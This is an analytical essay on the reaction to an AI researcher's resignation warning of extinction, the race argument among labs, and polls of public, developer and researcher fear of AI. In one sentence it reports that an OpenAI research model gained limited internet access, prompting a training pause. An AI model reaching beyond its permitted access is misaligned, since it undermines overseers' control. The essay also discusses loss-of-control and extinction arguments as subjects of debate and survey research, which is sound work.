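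Other critics objected to the number. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares lab employees' estimates to a late-night dorm conversation, because nobody has a method for working them out. It also warns left-leaning critics against reflexively dismissing the whole story. Within a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for "we really don't know", but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares how it sounds to outsiders with Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, but calling the danger negligible is also a judgement about probability, and critics have no better method for making it.

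Sebastian Benthall, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), wanted to know what the danger was supposed to be. He used a standard formula for risk:

$$R = H \times E \times V$$

Here $H$ is the probability of a hazard, $E$ is the value of what is exposed to it, and $V$ is how vulnerable the exposed people or things are. Those exposed are everyone alive and everyone who might live later. But he complained that "AI" is not a hazard in the way that a flood is, and that nobody can estimate the probability of something so vague.

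Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* names one hazard, a virus designed with AI's help. Its author, the economist Noah Smith, agrees that AI researchers rarely think hard about how the killing would happen. He admits that many biologists doubt even a superintelligence could design such a virus without much better data, but urges readers to ignore them because experts also underestimated AI in mathematics. The biologists may be wrong about how far AI can get without experiments, but success in mathematics does not show that they are, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while someone has to grow a virus and test it on living things.

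Some of Coxon's supporters on LessWrong saw an opportunity. The following Monday, Maxime Fournes, who runs the campaign group PauseAI, posted *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, which was unusual in tone for LessWrong. Fournes gave its epistemic status as "Hopeful, stressed, terrified, ecstatic" and asked people who work on AI safety to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and politicians and organising protests, because the public's interest would not last.

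### Coxon's shares and the charge of a campaign

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He still owned OpenAI shares, which could gain value if alarming posts make AI companies look powerful, but would lose value if governments took his advice and banned further progress. His finances are some evidence that he was sincere, but they don't help establish whether he was right.

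Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher who wants to build AGI, accused Coxon of taking part in an organised campaign. The evidence in Goertzel (2026), *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, is mostly about Coxon's past. In 2021 he was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology, which has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, the foundation of the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. An effective altruist careers charity has long advised people to take jobs at AI labs and change them from within.

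Goertzel concedes that the recipient records no longer seem to be public. Even if every detail is right, a scholarship in 2022 does not show that anyone planned a resignation in 2026. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes him an unlikely sponsor of an attack on the company just before its shares go on sale. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, complained that people were spreading lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

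Goertzel's history weakens the common assumption that Coxon was frightened by what he saw inside the labs. If he already feared superintelligence before he joined OpenAI, his fear is weaker evidence of what is inside them. The same applies to Hubinger, who has been a fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Labs that advertise their concern about extinction attract people who share it, so a poll of their staff will always find many who do. Better evidence would come from employees who arrived as sceptics and changed their minds.

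### "If they believe it, why do they build it?"

PauseAI had asked lab employees this question in August, in *Into the endgame*: "What are you doing?" Coxon expected the question and gave a different answer for each company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Marks also gave commercial incentives as a reason.

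The argument from the race can be sound. Suppose a careless company is going to build superintelligence and there is a 20 percent chance that this kills everyone. A more careful company could do it with a 10 percent chance. If the careful company enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to

$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 15\%$$

But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry. If this adds five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is back at 20 percent, and if it adds more, the careful company has increased the overall risk. The figures are invented, but this added risk is the weakest point in the argument. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build AI more safely, and the two companies now compete intensely. Nobody knows how much more slowly OpenAI would have moved without that competition.

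People in the race also tend to be poor judges of the alternative. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. In his posts he argued that rushing to solve alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". That seems right, because people who say they have no choice should at least have tried hard to create an alternative.

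On LessWrong, Michaël Trazzi divides people who fear superintelligence into three groups. Some think stopping the race is nearly impossible and try to make the result safe, while others think safety is nearly impossible during a race and try to stop it. A third group is unsure and wants to fund both approaches. Hubinger and Coxon could therefore agree about the danger but make opposite choices about where to work. Paul Christiano, who warned that most people could die if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned.

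Someone who fears AI might still build it because competitors will, but anyone who sincerely feels trapped in that race should welcome a law that slows every competitor equally. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for binding rules two days before Coxon's posts, and Noahpinion takes the bosses' support for a slowdown as proof that they mean it, since upstarts could use one to catch up. Their support may be less of a sacrifice than that, because a rule that slows everyone could also protect the leaders. Their companies have often lobbied against regulation, and that lobbying is a better guide to their intentions than their essays. They can correctly reply that an American law would not bind Chinese companies, but that is also a reason to seek a treaty.

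Azeem Azhar, an investor and writer, proposed another test. He wrote that if Anthropic was honest, the risk of extinction had better appear in the prospectus for its share sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). But lawyers fill prospectuses with every conceivable danger to avoid being sued, so investors would learn more if extinction were left out than if it were included.

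### What had changed by December

Congress had passed nothing. The House of Representatives began a seven-week recess soon after the posts. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One revised a bill that Representative Lori Trahan had introduced before Coxon resigned, and Sanders had also been drafting his ban before then. Coxon did not start such bills, but he probably made them easier to promote.

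OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down a little, but much less than Coxon had asked. Both had paused some training before his posts. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since smaller-scale research would continue.

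The public lost interest in Coxon sooner than in his subject. His post got nearly all its views within four days, and Fournes had correctly expected the peak of interest to be brief. But on 5 October Marcus argued on Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that the White House's safety framework was not enough, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. Lambert had feared that the episode would leave little room for people who worry about AI but not about extinction, but at least one of them, Marcus, still had an audience.

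The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander continued the argument in open letters. Pinker objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing, and that any mind can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right definition, and that later models will eventually surpass people. This answers the objection about definitions but not the one about experiments, and the need for experiments could slow a superintelligence considerably. Pinker returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November 2026, eleven weeks after Coxon's posts. Cegłowski and Gray had argued over the same two points almost ten years earlier.

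## What surveys show about fear among the public, developers and AI researchers

Polls that ask the same question before and after an event are a better guide to fear than the number of views on Jacob Coxon's first post, which does not show how many people it frightened. Few pollsters have repeated the same question for long. Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI capture a single moment, so people who think they have found a trend have often compared answers to two different questions.

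### Concern since ChatGPT

Two series of American surveys go back far enough to be useful. The Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. YouGov, a polling company with an online panel, asks how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026) and the percentage who told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned.

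| Poll | Recent event | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | | 37 | |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT, two weeks before | 38 | |
| April 2023 | Pause letter, *Time* article | | 46 |
| August 2023 | Extinction statement, in May | 52 | |
| November 2023 | | | 43 |
| August 2024 | | 51 | |
| November–December 2024 | | | 36 |
| March 2025 | | | 37 |
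| June 2025 | *AI 2027*, in April | 50 | 43 |
| June 2026 | | 52 | |

Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Pew's December 2022 poll found almost the same level of concern about AI as a year earlier, although many respondents had probably not tried the chatbot yet. The share who were more concerned than excited then rose by 14 points in less than eight months and has stayed within two points of that level since. Most of the rise came from the group that was equally concerned and excited, which fell from 46 to 36 percent. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15 to 10 percent.

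The rise coincided with the burst of attention to AI in 2023, but Pew's figures cannot show what caused it. Between the two polls, OpenAI released GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement, and millions of people used a chatbot for the first time. Any of these could have worried people, and some of the worry may have been about homework or jobs.

Fear of extinction, by contrast, fell between April 2023 and November 2024. On 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* appeared, 46 percent of the 20,810 adults YouGov (2023) surveyed said they were concerned. The extinction statement came out eight weeks later. The figure was 43 percent when YouGov (2023) asked again that November and 36 percent a year later, as MarketingProfs reported. A brief rise in June 2023 could have occurred between polls, but the statement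 did not raise fear of extinction for long. The series has no reading from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether 46 percent was already a peak.

Concern about extinction returned to 43 percent in June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). *AI 2027* had come out in April, but it can hardly have caused the rise directly. Even if its website's first million visitors had all been American adults, they would have made up less than half a percent of the adult population. The increase is also only just larger than chance could explain, since each poll had a margin of error of about four points. Americans were also becoming more negative about AI in general. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, two months before the disappointment over GPT-5. It then stopped rising, and was 46 percent at the start of April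 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Pew found no such dip. The two surveys asked different questions, and about half of Gallup's respondents in 2026 chose the middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. People can keep giving that answer while their worry steadily grows or fades. A writer can therefore cite a reputable survey series to show that concern has soared, stayed flat or returned to where it began.

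### September 2026

Coxon's resignation should be a good test because so many people heard about its aftermath. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Yet The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36 percent in August. That was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but two polls of about 1,300 people can differ by nearly four points by chance. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

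Other polls showed more change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), about a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both report growing concern. Worry may have grown on some questions and not on others. Someone who already thought AI did more harm than good could not report greater fear on Quinnipiac's question.

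Fear of extinction is harder to track, because the most prominent September polls used new questions. Quinnipiac found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. In June 2025, YouGov found 43 percent concerned that AI "will cause" the end of humanity. It is much easier to be concerned about a possible threat, so the size of any rise can't be calculated from these two figures. There was probably some increase, because Quinnipiac interviewed people in the same month that television presenters were discussing the subject.

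By October, 64 percent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A Fox News poll in January had found a similar figure, 59 percent, but the five-point difference means very little because the pollsters and questions were different.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, which suggests that coverage has some immediate effect. The polls suggest that the effect on fear of extinction fades within months unless something renews it. General concern about AI lasts longer, perhaps because people keep encountering AI at work and on their phones but have no such contact with a superintelligence.

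### Who became more worried

Overall concern about AI has stayed flat in Pew's surveys since 2023 because large, opposite changes among Democrats and Republicans cancelled out. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 46 to 56 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 59 to 49 percent. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose by 18 points, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14.

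Fear of extinction has also come to divide people by politics. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Hype alone should have raised fear among conservatives too, since they saw the same chatbots and many of the same headlines. Politics is a more likely reason for the gap. President Trump has championed the industry and resisted calls for a slowdown, and people often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. This explanation fits the direction of both changes, though neither series proves it. The most extreme fear, however, is equally common in both parties. In a Politico poll taken from 13 to 15 September, 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly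 destroy humanity, as The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports.

Concern has risen about as much among young adults as among Democrats since 2021. The share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. They also became more familiar with AI over those two years, which counts against the idea that people stop fearing AI once they get to know it.

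People who use AI often are nevertheless more cheerful about it. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 27 percent of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to harm society. Weekly users made up 32 percent of the sample, and 47 percent of the whole sample expected harm, so the figure for everyone else must have been

$$\frac{47 - 0.32 \times 27}{0.68} \approx 56 \text{ percent}$$

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears found a smaller gap in 2026. According to Kishor Alo, a Bangladeshi magazine, 46 percent of people who used AI weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55 percent of people who never used it. Neither result shows that using AI makes people less afraid, because those who dislike it have less reason to use it.

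### How much extinction matters to people

Americans worry more about nearly everything else AI might do than about human extinction. In March 2026, YouGov found that 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy, while 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents harming it on their own. Two weeks earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more concern about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing it on its own.

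Worry about jobs is widespread and growing. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. Pew, which asked about the next 20 years, found a rise from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. But most people expect the losses to fall on somebody else. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI barely changed, from 35 percent in July 2023 to 36 percent in April 2026. Personal worry may be starting to grow, however. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier.

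Electricity can worry people more than job losses do. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 percent said their biggest concern was higher electricity costs, 24 percent said blackouts and 21 percent said job losses. This fits the hostility to data centres that voters were expressing to politicians by September.

The clearest evidence on whether voters treat AI as a priority is a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran in late May and early June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

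By the same figures, voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as an important issue. If 25 of the 27 points belong to people who did not give AI priority, about 2 points belong to people who did, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction. That leaves about 4 of the 6 points for AI as a priority to the other 73 percent of voters, a rate of between 5 and 6 percent.

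Coxon's resignation did not push AI to the top of voters' concerns either. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran mattered most to voters in October. Half called the economy extremely important to their vote, and the same share said so of healthcare, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

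In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85 percent of chatbot users found chatbots helpful. People can consistently hold both views, because one person's refusal to use a chatbot would not make a superintelligence any less likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes it as strange that people say AI will destroy humanity and then ask a chatbot to draft an email, but it is stranger that the belief has so little effect on votes. Some people may feel that no politician could do anything about the risk. Others have probably never thought about extinction until a pollster asks, and choose "somewhat likely" because it commits them to nothing.

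### How wording changes the answer

Two YouGov polls from the summer of 2025 show that the level of fear a poll finds depends heavily on the question. In June, 43 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. In August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. The top answers were nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34 percent) and a pandemic (26 percent). In each of the Western countries where YouGov asked this question, only 9 to 16 percent chose robots or AI.

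The June and August results differ because the questions differed, not because public opinion collapsed in seven weeks. June respondents said how they felt about one named danger, so they could express concern about AI without weighing it against other dangers. August respondents could choose only three dangers. Someone who was quite worried about AI but more worried about war, climate change and disease would count as concerned about AI in June but not in August. YouGov had found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

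News coverage can produce a similar change after the poll is over. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) adds together three groups from the Politico poll, the 17 percent who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20 percent who saw a significant risk and the 26 percent who saw a moderate one. Leaving out the last group would have given 37 percent. It isn't obvious which figure is right, since even Evan Hubinger, who puts the risk at more than 10 percent, might well have chosen "moderate".

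### Developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known survey of developers. About 49,000 people answered in 2025. 84 percent used AI tools in their work or planned to, but only 60 percent viewed the tools favourably, down from more than 70 percent in 2023 and 2024. More respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI's output (46 percent) than trusted it (33 percent), and their most common complaint was about answers that were almost right. 64 percent did not see AI as a threat to their jobs, down from 68 percent a year earlier.

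These developers were volunteers who visit one website, and AI has improved considerably since they answered. Their distrust was also about bugs, so the survey, like the studies of sentiment on Reddit and Hacker News, shows people becoming more annoyed with tools they use every day. It does not measure whether they fear extinction.

YouGov's March 2026 poll found that 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41 percent of all Americans. Fewer technology workers were undecided, so the share who said they were not concerned was also higher, at 51 percent compared with 45 percent of all Americans. The two groups appear about equally afraid, though the sample of technology workers is small. In YouGov's survey a few weeks later, 15 percent of respondents, or about 165 people, had worked in technology,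 and a group of that size has a margin of error of nearly eight points. The category also includes salespeople and recruiters as well as developers.

People who think they understand AI may be more afraid of it. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent overall. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and some may feel well informed because they have watched many alarming videos about AI.

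### AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers' views on extinction is now three years old. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and in January 2024 it reported 2,778 responses in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was about 16 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. The 5 percent includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, though it is often quoted as the chance that everyone dies.

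Small changes in the question changed people's estimates. AI Impacts asked another randomly chosen group for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would lead to the same outcome, and the median doubled to 10 percent. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Describing how the disaster would happen probably made it easier to imagine.

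Researchers' answers about timing were even less consistent. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The dates are almost 70 years apart, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Either date alone gives an incomplete picture of what experts believe.

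Only 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. If people worried about AI were keener to answer, the results exaggerate the field's concern. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Suppose the true share among respondents was 45 percent and that researchers who ignored the invitation were only half as likely to agree. The share of the whole field would then be

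$$0.15 \times 45 + 0.85 \times 22.5 \approx 26 \text{ percent}$$

Even if response bias were strong, about a quarter of researchers would put the danger at one in ten or higher. That is a far larger minority than one would expect from Andrew Ng's joke about Mars. The exact percentages are unreliable because the response rate was low, but the worry is still not a fringe view.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to look for the reasons behind the disagreement. They fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Seventy-eight percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument about gaining power that Bostrom's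 book had made well known on the forums a decade earlier. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Field infers that explaining the concepts would help. It might, but fear of AI could also lead researchers to read about how it might kill them. A researcher could also reject the argument without knowing its technical name. An experiment would settle this better than a survey, by giving the argument to a random half of a group of sceptics and asking everyone again some months later. The result does show that many experts who dismiss the extinction argument have never come across its fourth step.

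Researchers also disagree about how AI will progress. In a 2025 survey of 475 people by the AI society AAAI, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People who hold this view have much less reason to worry about losing control of AGI soon. AI has advanced quickly since then, so both this survey and AI Impacts' large one are poor evidence of what researchers think at the end of 2026.

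### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a theory of who doubts a technology in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built guidance systems knew how much guesswork went into the claims about their accuracy. Opponents of the missiles, such as people who preferred bombers, doubted the claims because they distrusted the organisations making them. The most confident people belonged to the missile programme or depended on it, but saw only the finished figures. Uncertainty was therefore high among those closest to the work, lower at a middle distance and high again further away, and MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

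The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen later found that builders are not always so candid. She reported in 2005 that some climate modelers became attached to their models and lost sight of the faults, while meteorologists who worked with observations could be more critical. The left-hand side of MacKenzie's curve may therefore be lower than he drew it.

If the trough applies to AI risk, surveys should find that staff at frontier labs and the public are worried, and that programmers who use the labs' products are the least worried. Other researchers should fall between the lab staff and the programmers.

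| Group | General attitude | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | No random survey | Hubinger: above 10% within ten years |
| AI researchers | 15% more concerned than excited | Median estimate of 5% |
| Programmers and technology workers | 60% of developers favour AI tools | 43% concerned |
| American public | 51% more concerned than excited | 41% concerned |

AI experts are much less worried about AI in general than the public is. Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024, most of whom had presented work at conferences. Only 15 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 51 percent of the public that August. These experts include people who build AI, who on MacKenzie's theory should have more doubts than people who only use it, but the figures show no sign of that. Instead, worry seems to increase with distance from the work.

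Technology workers and the public gave nearly the same answer about extinction, so there is no dip there either. For the trough to exist, lab staff would have to be more frightened than other researchers, and the evidence for this comes from people who chose to speak. Hubinger and Samuel Marks work on safety, and more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed July's statement on pacing AI. Nobody has surveyed a random sample of lab employees, including those who dismiss their colleagues' fears. Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned fits MacKenzie's theory, but those staff may have been promoted at companies whose founders were already concerned.

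Applying the missile theory to AI raises a deeper difficulty. Someone who doubted a missile's accuracy doubted that it would work, but the extinction argument needs AI to work extremely well, so doubt about the technology can make a person less afraid. A programmer who spends the afternoon correcting an AI's code may trust it less than anyone and therefore consider talk of superintelligence absurd. A researcher at a frontier lab may be certain that the next model will be far more capable and have no idea how to make it safe. MacKenzie's curve shows one kind of uncertainty, but AI involves at least two, about whether it will become powerful and whether people could then control it. Pollsters nearly always ask about the fear that results from both, so a sceptic who doubts AI will become powerful gives the same answer as an optimist who expects people to control it.
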